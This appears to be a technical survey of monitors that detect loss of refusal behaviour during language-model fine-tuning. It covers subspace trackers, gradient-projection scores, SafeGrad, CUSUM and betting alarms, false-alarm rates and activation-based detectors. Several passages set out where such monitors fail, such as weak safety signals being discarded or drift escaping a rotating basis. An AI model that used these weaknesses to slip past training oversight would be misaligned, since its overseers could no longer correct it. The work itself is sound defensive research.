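A tracker that drops the weakest direction can miss one that keeps recurring. Let k = 1, and suppose the tracker holds the first axis with singular value 3, and so energy 9. The vector (0, 2) then arrives three times. Each time, the tracker discards it entirely because its singular value, 2, is less than 3. The second axis has received more total energy (12) than the first, but without fading, the tracker would never switch to it.

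### Frequent Directions

Frequent Directions, which Edo Liberty introduced in 2013, avoids this problem by shrinking all directions together. It keeps a sketch, a small matrix B with ℓ rows, and inserts new vectors into the empty rows. When the sketch is full, the algorithm computes its singular value decomposition and subtracts the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values, which empties at least one row.

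In the same example with ℓ = 2, the first new vector gives energies of 9 and 4 along the first and second axes, which shrink to 5 and 0. The second vector gives 5 and 4, which shrink to 1 and 0. The third gives 1 and 4, which shrink to 0 and 3, so the sketch has switched from the first axis to the second.

The algorithm also has an error guarantee. Let A be the matrix whose rows are all the vectors so far, and let Aⱼ be its best approximation of rank j. In the refined analysis that Liberty later published with colleagues, for every unit vector u and every j below ℓ,

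0 ≤ ‖Au‖² − ‖Bu‖² ≤ ‖A − Aⱼ‖² / (ℓ − j)

With j = 0, the sketch underestimates the energy in any direction by at most 1/ℓ of the total. In the example, the total is 21, so the error can be at most 10.5. The actual error is 9 on each axis.

This guarantee is weak for a small sketch. With ℓ = 8, a direction can lose up to 12.5% of the total energy, so one that holds 0.5% may disappear entirely. Guaranteeing that the sketch keeps part of it takes more than 200 rows, or more than 120 if the 20 leading directions hold half the energy. The sketch also gives old and new data the same weight, so late in a long run it responds slowly to changes in direction unless the user regularly scales B down.

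### Rotating the subspace

Another family of trackers treats the whole subspace as a point in the Grassmannian, the space of all k-dimensional subspaces, and moves that point a small step along a shortest path. GROUSE (Balzano, Nowak and Recht, 2010) does this one vector at a time, even when some of the vector's entries are missing. *SubTrack++* (Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla, 2025) applies the idea to the gradients of language models.

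They first split the gradient into a part inside the subspace, with coordinates A = UᵀG, and a residual R = G − UA. The matrix 2RAᵀ gives the rotation of U that reduces the residual fastest. They keep only its leading singular component, σyzᵀ, and rotate the single direction Uz toward y:

U ← U + [(cos ησ − 1)Uz + (sin ησ)y]zᵀ

(The printed formula uses −2RAᵀ, which with a positive step size would turn the basis away from the gradient. This is presumably a slip.)

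For U = (1, 0)ᵀ and G = (1, 1)ᵀ, the residual is (0, 1)ᵀ and σ = 2. With η = 0.1, the basis rotates by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, to (0.98, 0.20)ᵀ. As with Oja's rule, a gradient of (0, 1)ᵀ would not rotate the basis, because A would be zero.

Each update rotates only one direction, which limits the damage from a noisy gradient but slows the tracker down when several directions turn at once. If the step size shrinks over time, the basis generally settles. Rajabi and colleagues keep the step size constant so the basis can keep following changes.

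In pretraining a Llama model with 1 billion weights, SubTrack++ reached a loss of 4.51, compared with 6.53 for GaLore. SubTrack++ also converts Adam's running averages to the new basis after each rotation and adds back a rescaled version of the part of the gradient outside the subspace. Either could explain the improvement, so the lower loss doesn't show that its subspace was more accurate than GaLore's.

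### What tracking costs

*GRASS* (Muhamed, Li et al., 2024) estimates that a full decomposition of an m × n matrix takes mn·min(m, n) operations and that a projection onto k directions takes kmn. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and k = 8, these come to 68.7 billion and 134 million multiply-adds, a 512-fold difference.

The basis has 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers. Llama-2-7B has 224 large matrices in its layers, seven in each of 32. If all of them were 4096 × 4096 (some are larger), the bases would take up about 15 MB at 16 bits per number, compared with roughly 13 GB for the model. Projecting all 224 gradients would take 30 billion multiply-adds per step. This is a small addition to training. Computing the gradient of one matrix from b tokens takes about mnb operations, and the projection adds a fraction k/b of that, or 0.2% for a batch of 4,096 tokens.

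The trackers compare as follows for one such matrix. The costs are rough counts for processing one gradient.

| Tracker | Numbers stored | Multiply-adds | When the subspace turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic SVD | 32,768 | 68.7 billion, once every T steps | No change for up to T steps, then a new basis |
| Oja's rule | 32,768 | 270 million | Turns gradually, at a speed set by η |
| Incremental SVD | 32,776 | 1.5 billion | Follows strong new directions at once, can miss weak ones |
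| Frequent Directions, ℓ = 8 | 65,536 | 0.8 billion | Turns once the new directions have enough total energy |
| Grassmannian rotation | 32,768 | 270 million | Rotates one direction per update |

(Frequent Directions stores 16 rows here, so that it can process eight columns at a time.)

Periodic SVD takes 344 million multiply-adds per step when spread over 200 steps, about as many as Oja's rule. This count somewhat understates how slow SVD is in comparison, because graphics processors multiply matrices far more efficiently than they decompose them. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, 8-bit GaLore ran 17% slower than 8-bit Adam, though a separate memory-saving technique caused part of the slowdown.

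With LoRA, a standard factorization of the adapter matrices A and B gives the exact singular values and directions of BA in roughly a million multiply-adds, so measuring drift does not require a tracking algorithm.

### Do gradients stay in a small subspace?

Tracking makes sense only if the gradients have a stable set of main directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) gives the best-known evidence that they do. In small image classifiers with k classes, nearly all of the gradient's energy lay in the span of the Hessian's top k eigenvectors after a short period of training. For ten classes, this span is a ten-dimensional subspace of the full weight space. It changed little after about 100 steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

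Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether the model learns in this small subspace. They trained small networks, including a transformer, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a random batch. They projected every update onto the leading subspace once the gradients lay almost entirely in it, and the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part of every update that lay in the leading subspace, the loss fell as fast as before, even though this removed most of the update.

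A loss with two weights illustrates how this can happen:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

The loss is very steep along x and nearly flat along y. Training quickly brings x close to zero, but SGD noise keeps moving it away. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.8% of its squared length lies along x, even though y accounts for 71% of the remaining loss. The steps along x mostly cancel, so the lasting progress is along y.

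When Song and colleagues switched to gradients computed from all the training data, the alignment with the leading subspace vanished almost at once, but the weights still followed nearly the same path with either method. Two runs can therefore have almost the same drift while their gradients lie in different subspaces, and a monitor that tracked the gradients would treat them as very different.

Later work broadly supports this. In *BSFA* (2025), step size inside the leading subspace mostly affected training stability, while step size outside it determined speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several machines trained copies of a model and periodically averaged them. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) replicated the main results but found that training without the leading subspace from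 the start often failed at high learning rates.

### Two estimates from the same step

The trackers for language models use the leading singular vectors of each gradient matrix, not the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, asked whether those vectors are a stable property of the gradient. He split a batch into two halves at the same training step and computed the 128 leading directions from each. He measured the distance between the two subspaces by

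√(2r − 2Σcos θᵢ) / √(2r)

where the θᵢ are the r angles between matching directions. The distance is 0 for identical subspaces and 1 for perpendicular ones.

In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the distance was 0.725 between the two halves and 0.742 between two estimates a full refresh interval apart, so most of the apparent rotation was sampling noise. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible across the halves. That number fell from about 50 in a model with 70 million weights to about 21 in one with 6.9 billion.

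The basis is unstable because the gradient's singular values have no clear gap at the cutoff. At most about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's energy, and the rest decline so smoothly that the 128th singular value is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th. A small amount of noise can therefore swap the directions around the cutoff. Averaging over 64 times as much data did not create a gap. In a model with 1 billion weights, even a basis averaged over 10,000 steps moved by 84% of the maximum at each refresh.

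GaLore still trains well because it only needs a basis that captures enough energy, and many different bases do. In the same 1-billion-weight model, the captured share stayed between 67% and 73% even though the basis was almost completely replaced at every refresh. *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) replaces the SVD with random directions, arguing that the SVD can't extract meaningful information when noise dominates the gradient. The success of these optimizers is therefore not evidence that their subspaces are meaningful.

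The claim in Thomas's title is too strong for a monitor with k = 8, since he finds well over eight reproducible directions in every language model he reports on. The leading eight may be quite stable. This might also help to explain why *Breaking the Frozen Subspace* (2025) reports the opposite problem, that the dominant subspace stops changing during pretraining and confines the weight updates to similar subspaces. The two papers may also measure stability differently. But if a weak safety component lies beyond the reproducible directions, tracking more directions would mostly add noise.

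### Measurements during fine-tuning

Thomas used models that were being pretrained or had just finished pretraining. Fine-tuning gradients could be more stable, because the data is narrower and the weights move less, but there is little direct evidence for this.

In *ZO-Act*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the main directions of a layer's input activations change during fine-tuning. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three epochs on RTE, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. For the inputs to three query matrices, the leading direction barely changed, and the subspace spanned by the leading 32 directions changed only slightly. The original directions also still captured a clear share of the gradient's energy.

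The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of input activations and error signals, so its input directions lie in the span of the activations. If the activations are stable, this limits how much these directions can change. A tracker might therefore work better on input directions than on the output directions used in most safety experiments. However, the leading activation direction may be little more than the average activation, which would be much the same for harmful and harmless text.

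*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) relies on the main gradient directions drifting slowly, but does not measure the drift directly. In its system, most computers train on heavily compressed signals, while a few compute clean gradients that arrive 20 to 25 steps late. The system uses the main directions of these late gradients to filter noise out of the current ones. It matched ordinary training on several fine-tuning tasks, which suggests that a reference 25 steps old can still be useful. But the paper's theory assumes a gap in the singular values, which Thomas did not find at rank 128, and the paper supports its claim of slow drift with older work, including that of Gur-Ari and colleagues.

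Liu and colleagues measured rotation during LoRA fine-tuning, as described earlier. None of these measurements separates runs that lost safety from runs that kept it.

### High energy is not safety relevance

These trackers all keep the directions with the most energy, which may not be the ones that matter for refusals. If one safety-relevant output direction holds 0.5% of a gradient's energy, eight other directions with 0.6% each are enough to keep it out of the top eight. In Thomas's measurements, the directions that held half of the energy averaged at least 2.5% each, so a direction with 0.5% would probably rank well below eighth.

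A monitor that projected onto that direction would easily detect the signal. The chance level for one direction out of 4,096 is 0.024%, so 0.5% is 20 times what a random direction would capture. An energy tracker discards this signal. *Fira* (2024) similarly criticizes GaLore as an optimizer for losing the gradient information outside its subspace. An optimizer can make up for some of that loss when it next changes its basis, but the lost information may be all that matters for monitoring.

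A persistent push toward losing safety behavior would be easier to detect by tracking the drift of the weights than by tracking single gradients. However, the tracker would mainly find the direction in which the model learns its new task, which is also persistent and usually stronger.

A moving basis also interferes with adding up a weak signal over time. Suppose a monitor has accumulated a total of 10 along its one tracked direction, and the basis then turns by 60 degrees. The total along the new direction is 10 × cos 60° = 5. After two more 60-degree turns, each in a new direction, it is 1.25. The monitor has lost most of the accumulated total, even though the signal may have continued throughout.

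### Three designs for a monitor

The first design, an unsupervised tracker, follows the training gradients and needs no safety data. It could raise an alarm when the energy share inside its basis changes or when the basis rotates unusually fast. Thomas's results are discouraging for both, since the energy share hardly changed and most of the rotation was noise. A monitor could correct for the noise by splitting each batch in half, as he did, and counting only rotation beyond the difference between the halves. That might reveal a sudden change in the training data, but not whether the change affects refusals.

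The second design is to project onto a fixed reference built from safety data before training starts. Besides finding weak components, a fixed basis makes it cheap to measure drift. The projected drift is

Uᵀ(Wₜ − W₀) = UᵀWₜ − UᵀW₀

so the monitor can compute UᵀW₀ once and store 32,768 numbers per matrix instead of a second copy of the model. With a moving basis this fails, because the projection of W₀ onto the new directions is no longer available. (The two terms are nearly equal, so the monitor should store them at 32 bits.)

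A fixed reference can also keep the sign that a subspace loses. Write a rank-8 reference direction as V = PQᵀ, where P and Q are both 4096 × 8. Then

⟨G, V⟩ = ⟨PᵀG, Qᵀ⟩

The monitor computes the usual projection, PᵀG, and multiplies it entry by entry with Qᵀ, which adds only 32,768 multiply-adds. Storing Q as well as P increases the memory for the references from 15 to about 30 MB. The same formula works for the drift. This design's weakness is that the reference goes out of date as the weights move.

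The third design addresses this by re-estimating the reference on safety data during training. The extra computation is mainly the gradients on the safety examples. With 100 safety examples of the same length as the training data and batches of eight, re-estimating every 100 steps adds 100 gradients to every 800, or 12.5%. Re-estimating every 25 steps adds 50%, or 5% with only ten examples. A separate computer could do this work on a slightly old copy of the weights, as in the system of Ramasinghe and colleagues, so that training doesn't pause. The result would then arrive some steps late, which matters little in a run of thousands of steps but could be too late in an attack that takes 25 steps.

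Trackers would be more useful in this third design than in the first. If a tracker receives gradients from refusals instead of the training data, its highest-energy directions are by construction the ones to which refusals are most sensitive. Frequent Directions suits this design because it combines new and old gradients without storing them all. The monitor should first scale each gradient to length 1. Gradients of refusals grow as refusals become less likely, as in the earlier logistic example, so without scaling, gradients taken after the model is damaged would outweigh the earlier ones.

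| | Unsupervised tracker | Fixed reference | Re-estimated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data | None | Before training | Before and during training |
| Multiply-adds per matrix and step | 270 million | 134 million | 134 million, plus the safety gradients |
| Safety component with 0.5% of the energy | Probably missed | Detectable | Detectable |
| Sensitive directions rotate | Follows the training data, not safety | Becomes outdated | Follows, with a delay |
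| Drift without a second copy of the model | No | Yes | Only since the last re-estimate |

There seems to be no published test of a subspace tracker as a safety detector. Zhao et al., Rajabi et al. and Muhamed et al. evaluated their methods by loss or task accuracy, memory and speed. *SafeAnchor* comes closest to the third design, but it uses its re-estimated subspace to block updates, not to raise an alarm. The fixed reference needs the least compute and is the easiest to interpret, so it is the natural baseline for testing the other two.

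## From a drift score to an alarm

A monitor that projects weight updates onto a reference direction produces a series of scores, and someone has to decide when those scores justify interrupting a training run. That decision depends on which score the monitor uses, how the score behaves in harmless runs, and how many runs and weight matrices the monitor checks.

### Choosing the score

Let δₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁ be the change in the weights at step t, and let V̂ be a danger direction scaled to length 1. The single-step cosine is

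cₜ = ⟨δₜ, V̂⟩ / ‖δₜ‖

The accumulated projection, which Wang and colleagues tracked, is the sum of these cosines, each multiplied by the length of its step:

p(t) = ‖δ₁‖c₁ + ‖δ₂‖c₂ + … + ‖δₜ‖cₜ

A single cosine is noisy because it depends on a few training examples. If the cosines in a run that erodes safety behavior average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about one in six is negative. Multiplying each cosine by its step length and adding up the results cancels much of the noise, but makes the score depend on the learning rate. A thousand steps of length 0.01 with an average cosine of 0.05 give a total projection of 0.5, and steps ten times as long give 5.

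Some dependence on step length is useful, because longer steps do more damage. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 90% math problems and 10% harmful answers. As they raised the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and then 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share of harmful responses rose from 14.8% to 27.6% and then 43.2%. A cosine ignores step length, so it could be the same in all three runs.

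Measuring how far the weights move, without the direction, is not enough either. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a detector from activations and compared it with simpler scores in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. One of these scores, the total size of the LoRA update, missed 50.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16.7% of the safe ones.

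Short answers distort all of these scores because they tend to have large gradients. Scaling each example's update to length 1, as Wang and colleagues did module by module, solves this for individual examples, but one long gradient can still dominate a batch if only the batch's total gradient is scaled. For example, a batch might have eight perpendicular gradients, seven of length 1 and one of length 10. The long one accounts for 100/107, or 93%, of the sum's squared length, so the sum points in nearly the same direction.

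| Score | Noise | Effect of a higher learning rate | Effect of short answers | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step cosine | High | None directly | Can dominate a batch's direction | Yes |
| Accumulated projection | Low after many steps | Grows in proportion | Can dominate direction and, without Adam, step length | Yes |
| Energy ratio of the drift | Low after many steps | None directly | Same as for the projection | No |

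The energy ratio is the weakest choice because it has no sign and was the same for useful and harmful updates in the subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues tested.

### SafeGrad's test at every step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use the sign of an inner product as a test at every training step. They compute one gradient on the user's data, g_user, and another on harmful prompts with safe responses, g_align. If ⟨g_user, g_align⟩ is negative, they remove the conflicting part of g_user with the same formula as safety-preserving fine-tuning. They then update the weights with

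g_final = g′_user + ρg_align

Here g′_user is the corrected gradient and ρ is usually 1. The second term also trains the model on safety at every step, so the method's success doesn't come from the conflict test alone.

Their preferred safety loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. This loss and its gradient are both zero at the start of training, so the test can't detect anything at the first step. After a small drift Δθ, the gradient is approximately FΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix on harmful prompts. The test therefore checks whether the next step would take the model further from its original answers, so it would also flag a step that made the model stricter.

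As a defense, SafeGrad worked well in the original experiments. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA to classify the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, replacing 5% to 25% of the data with harmful examples. On average, 49.4% of responses to harmful requests were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.0% with SafeGrad. Task accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

The advantage was smaller in experiments by Liu and colleagues, whose paper shares one author with the SafeGrad paper. With full fine-tuning on math and 10% harmful data, SafeGrad reduced the share of harmful responses from 27.6% to 18.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 27.3% to 9.5% for Gemma-2-9B. For undefended Llama, the share was 15.1% even when the data contained no harmful examples, so SafeGrad prevented 9.1 of the 12.5 points that the harmful data added. The two groups used different safety classifiers, which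 makes their absolute scores hard to compare.

Computing the extra gradient takes a lot of memory and time. Yi and colleagues multiplied the two and found that the KL loss raised the total from 7.32 to 27.71 GB-hours. Training on fixed safe responses instead took 14.43 GB-hours but left 11.7% of responses unsafe, compared with 4.4% for KL on the same data. Liu and colleagues recorded a larger slowdown, from 0.19 to 1.47 hours. A monitor could avoid most of this overhead by computing the safety gradient only every tenth step. If that gradient took as much computation as an ordinary training step, the overhead would be about 10%.

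The cosines that Yi and colleagues report are more relevant to detection than the defense itself:

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of g_user and g_align | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The cosine fell steadily as the data got worse, but the differences are small. If individual steps varied around these values with a standard deviation of 0.05, the cosine would be negative in 84% of steps with 25% harmful data and in 34% of steps with clean data. An alarm that went off in a third of clean steps would be useless. The same false positives hardly matter to a defense that corrects gradients, because correcting a gradient with a cosine of −0.05 removes only 0.25% of its squared length.

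Zero may also be the wrong threshold. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) uses a Safety Gradient Score that is negative when a gradient degrades safety. In ordinary fine-tuning, the score was negative on both harmful data and harmless math problems, so a sign test would have flagged both. Yi and colleagues found no conflict on clean data, but they measured it differently, and the sign may depend on the task.

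### What normal runs look like

A monitor can compare a score with its null distribution, the values it takes in clean runs (those that left safety intact), instead of with zero or chance. For eight directions out of 4,096, the chance level of the energy ratio is 8/4096, or about 0.2%. Clean runs can score well above that because real updates are structured. Suppose the energy ratio in clean runs on math averages 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A new run with a ratio of 2% is then at about ten times the chance level, but about one clean run in nine would score higher.

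The best clean runs for comparison differ from the suspicious ones only in what makes the data dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues created such pairs by fine-tuning four models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. The sensible answers caused almost no misalignment, but they still moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, and Qwen's 65% as far. A monitor that flagged any large movement would have flagged many of the harmless runs.

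The clean runs should also match the new run's task, LoRA rank and learning rate. Nghiem and colleagues set a threshold on LoRA runs and applied it to full fine-tuning of the same models, where it missed about 21.5% of the dangerous checkpoints. The activations drifted over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but reached their full displacement within 10 steps of full fine-tuning. Runs should be compared at the same step, too. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), harmless fine-tuning produced its largest gradients on the first tokens of answers, early in training, so a threshold based on late steps would give false alarms at the start of nearly every run. The early steps can't be ignored, because most of the safety loss also occurred then.

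A simple way to set the threshold is to use the highest score among n clean runs. If the new run is also clean and comparable, its chance of exceeding that score is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% false alarm rate requires 99 clean runs. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could collect these from past jobs, but it would have to test each model's behavior first. If 2% of past jobs had eroded safety, a set of 99 untested jobs would include at least one such job 86% of the time, and its score might well become the threshold.

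Testing the threshold on new runs is also worthwhile. *CURA* (2026), which monitors AI agents that operate computers, split 290 successful runs into separate sets for fitting the detector, choosing the threshold and testing it. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the average false alarm rate on the test runs was 5.6%, but the detector caught only 41% of failures. With a 5% limit, it caught 24%.

### CUSUM

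If erosion shifts every score slightly, a monitor can detect it sooner by adding up the evidence. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − κ)

Here xₜ is the score at step t, μ₀ is its average in clean runs, and κ is a small allowance called the slack. S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

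Suppose the single-step cosine averages 0.02 in clean runs and 0.05 during erosion, with κ = 0.01 and h = 0.4. In a clean run, S tends to fall by 0.01 per step, so it keeps returning to zero. During erosion it rises by 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.02 per step on average and reaches 0.4 after about 20 steps.

A single reading would be much less informative. If the standard deviation is 0.05, 1% of clean readings would exceed a threshold of about 0.136, but only 4% of readings during erosion would.

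The threshold h trades speed against false alarms. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses a standard approximation by David Siegmund for the average time to an alarm. For the example, it gives:

| Threshold h | Steps to a false alarm | Chance of one in a 1,000-step clean run | Steps to detect erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 430 | 90% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 11,900 | 8% | 40 |
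| 1.07 | 104,000 | 1% | 53 |

The threshold of 0.4 would therefore be far too low for long runs. Doubling it doubles the delay but makes false alarms almost 30 times rarer. A delay of 53 steps would be too long for the Llama models that lost their refusals within 25 steps, unless such fast erosion also produced higher scores. If the scores averaged 0.15, S would pass 1.07 in about nine steps.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) cites later proofs that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent readings. These results assume that the distributions before and after the change are known. For normally distributed scores, the best slack is half the expected shift, or 0.015 in the example.

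Readings from training are often not independent. In Adam's running average, older gradients usually fade by only 10% per step, so noise in one update carries over to the next. Ignoring Adam's rescaling, a long sum of updates has about 19 times the variance of a sum of independent updates of the same size. A threshold from Siegmund's formula would then be much too low. It is safer to run CUSUM on whole clean runs, record the highest S in each, and set h from those values. The cumulative projection p(t) would be a particularly bad choice for xₜ because each value includes all the earlier ones, so xₜ should be the new movement at each step.

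The baseline μ₀ also shouldn't come from the first steps of the run being monitored. If the data was harmful from the start, the monitor would treat harmful updates as normal.

### Checking at every step

The usual p-value guarantees a certain error rate only for a single test whose timing is fixed in advance. It loses that guarantee when an analyst keeps testing and stops at will, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out. In one alternative, a monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets at every step that the run is abnormal, at odds that are fair or unfavorable if the run is normal. In a normal run, the chance that its money ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same principle to test AI systems. When *CURA* replaced CUSUM with a betting method, 9.7% of successful runs set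 off an alarm, within the limit of 10%. The betting method gave earlier warnings than CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

Betting suits fine-tuning because it limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, but it is slow to detect erosion that starts late. With the numbers from the CUSUM example and the best possible bets, the monitor's money would reach $100 after about 26 steps if erosion began immediately. If the first 100 steps were normal, the monitor would lose nearly all its money during them and then need about 126 more steps to reach $100. CUSUM avoids this extra delay because S can't fall below zero.

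### Many matrices and many jobs

If a monitor tests each of the 224 large matrices in Llama-2-7B separately with a 1% false alarm rate, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is

1 − 0.99²²⁴ ≈ 89%

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by 224, giving about 0.0045% per matrix. Estimating such a small rate directly would take over 22,000 clean runs. A better option is to put the matrices' scores on a common scale and record the highest of the 224 in each clean run. The threshold then depends on only one number per run, so 99 clean runs are enough, even if the matrices are correlated.

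Summing the scores detects erosion spread across the model better than taking the highest score does. If the scores of all 224 matrices shift by 0.3 standard deviations and their noise is independent, the sum shifts by 0.3 × √224, or about 4.5 of its own standard deviations. If only one matrix's score shifts, by 4 standard deviations, the sum shifts by less than 0.3 of its own. Since researchers disagree about which layers matter most, a monitor could use both the sum and the highest score, and allow each a 0.5% false alarm rate.

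Checking a run repeatedly causes the same problem. Nghiem and colleagues' detector flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints. With 13 checkpoints per run, 23% of safe runs would have had a false alarm if errors were independent. But all five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so error rates per run are more informative than rates per checkpoint.

A company that monitors thousands of jobs will get some false alarms whatever it does. What it needs to know is the false discovery rate, which *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines as the expected share of detections that are false. This depends heavily on how common erosion is. Suppose a company runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 2% erode safety, and its detector has a 3% false positive rate and a 2% miss rate:

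| | Jobs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Eroding | 200 | 196 |
| Safe | 9,800 | 294 |
| Total | 10,000 | 490 |

Only 196 of the 490 alarms, or 40%, are real. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.5% would make 80% of the alarms real. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting computer intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that people in that field still underestimate how low a false alarm rate has to be.

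The problem can be easy to miss in experiments because so many of the cases are dangerous. In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous. With that mix, about 97% of alarms from a detector with the error rates in the table would be correct. Nobody knows what share of real fine-tuning jobs erode safety. If it were 20%, about 89% of alarms would be correct.

### What an alarm should trigger

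When most alarms are false, it is better to respond to an alarm by testing the model than by canceling the job. In the example, the company would test 490 models instead of 10,000. If the behavioral test caught 95% of the eroded models and wrongly failed 5% of the safe ones, independently of the detector's errors, 186 eroded models and about 15 safe ones would fail the test. About 93% of the remaining alarms would then be real.

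Pausing training while the test runs makes sense, particularly when the learning rate is high and the model could deteriorate within a few dozen steps. If the model passes, training could continue with more frequent tests. Passing doesn't prove that the alarm was false, because behavior can lag behind the weights, as it did in most of the runs that Wang and colleagues tracked.

If the model fails, the company can roll it back to an earlier checkpoint. CUSUM helps choose which one, because the last step at which S was zero is an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to find where an attack starts within a prompt. If the alarm sounds at step 553 and S was last zero at step 500, the company should restore a checkpoint from before step 500 and test that one too.

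Restarting with the same data and settings would probably cause the same damage again. Lowering the learning rate can help, but it can also lower accuracy on the task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the rate that kept harmful responses at 14.8% gave a math accuracy of 47.7%, compared with 64.7% at the next higher rate. Another option is to remove the examples responsible. *GradShield* (2026) scores every example for this purpose, which takes about as long as one epoch of fine-tuning. Doing this for every job would be wasteful, but it would be reasonable for the few that fail a behavioral test.

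## Detectors that have been tested

Developers can pause fine-tuning every few steps, send the model a few dozen harmful requests and count the refusals. A detector based on weights or activations is worth using only if it detects the loss of safety behavior sooner than this test, takes less compute, or finds problems the test would miss. Most detectors with published results use activations or check adapters after training. There seem to be no published error rates for a monitor that projects the change in weights onto a safety direction during training.

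### What a small refusal test can detect

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change such tests can detect. He asked each model the same questions twice, so the difference between the two samples showed how much the score varies by chance. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change in the refusal rate that the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so a test with 140 requests could detect changes about half that size.

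Even 35 requests are enough to detect the harmful fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues studied, which raised the harmfulness rate by about 50 points or more. So few requests could miss the smaller rise that benign fine-tuning can cause, such as the one from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2 after training on Alpaca. However, the measured refusal rate varies less when a model starts near 100% refusal, which makes such a rise easier to detect.

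A refusal test also raises false alarms. Kaplan's figures are for a test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, and about half of those errors would be apparent falls in the refusal rate. If a run includes 13 tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one false report of a fall is 28%. Asking the model more questions before stopping the run would remove most of these false reports.

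The test doesn't take much computation. Suppose each of the 35 requests has 50 tokens and each response has 200, for a total of 8,750 tokens. A training step on eight examples of 500 tokens processes 4,000 tokens, but the backward pass roughly triples the computation per token, so the step is equivalent to processing about 12,000. Running the test every 25 steps would therefore add about 3% to the computation. It would add more than 3% to the running time, because a model generates its tokens one at a time, but the responses can be cut short because the first sentence is usually enough to recognize a refusal.

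### Seven traits in the activations

Nghiem and colleagues' activation monitor is the detector that has been tested most thoroughly during training. It uses one activation direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the model's average activation under system prompts that ask for the trait, minus its average under prompts that contradict it. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and record how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses these seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

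Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a separate monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using four datasets, and tested the monitors on three other datasets. Across 468 checkpoints, the monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. (The first version of the paper gave 2.2% and 2.9%.) The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.989, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

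They also tried other inputs in place of the seven traits:

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Length of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The miss rate was 36.9% with seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humor and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions, so the choice of traits matters. Replacing the random forest with gradient-boosted trees, another method that combines decision trees, barely changed the miss rate but raised the false alarm rate from 2.0% to 11.6%. The 2.0% figure may therefore be partly due to luck.

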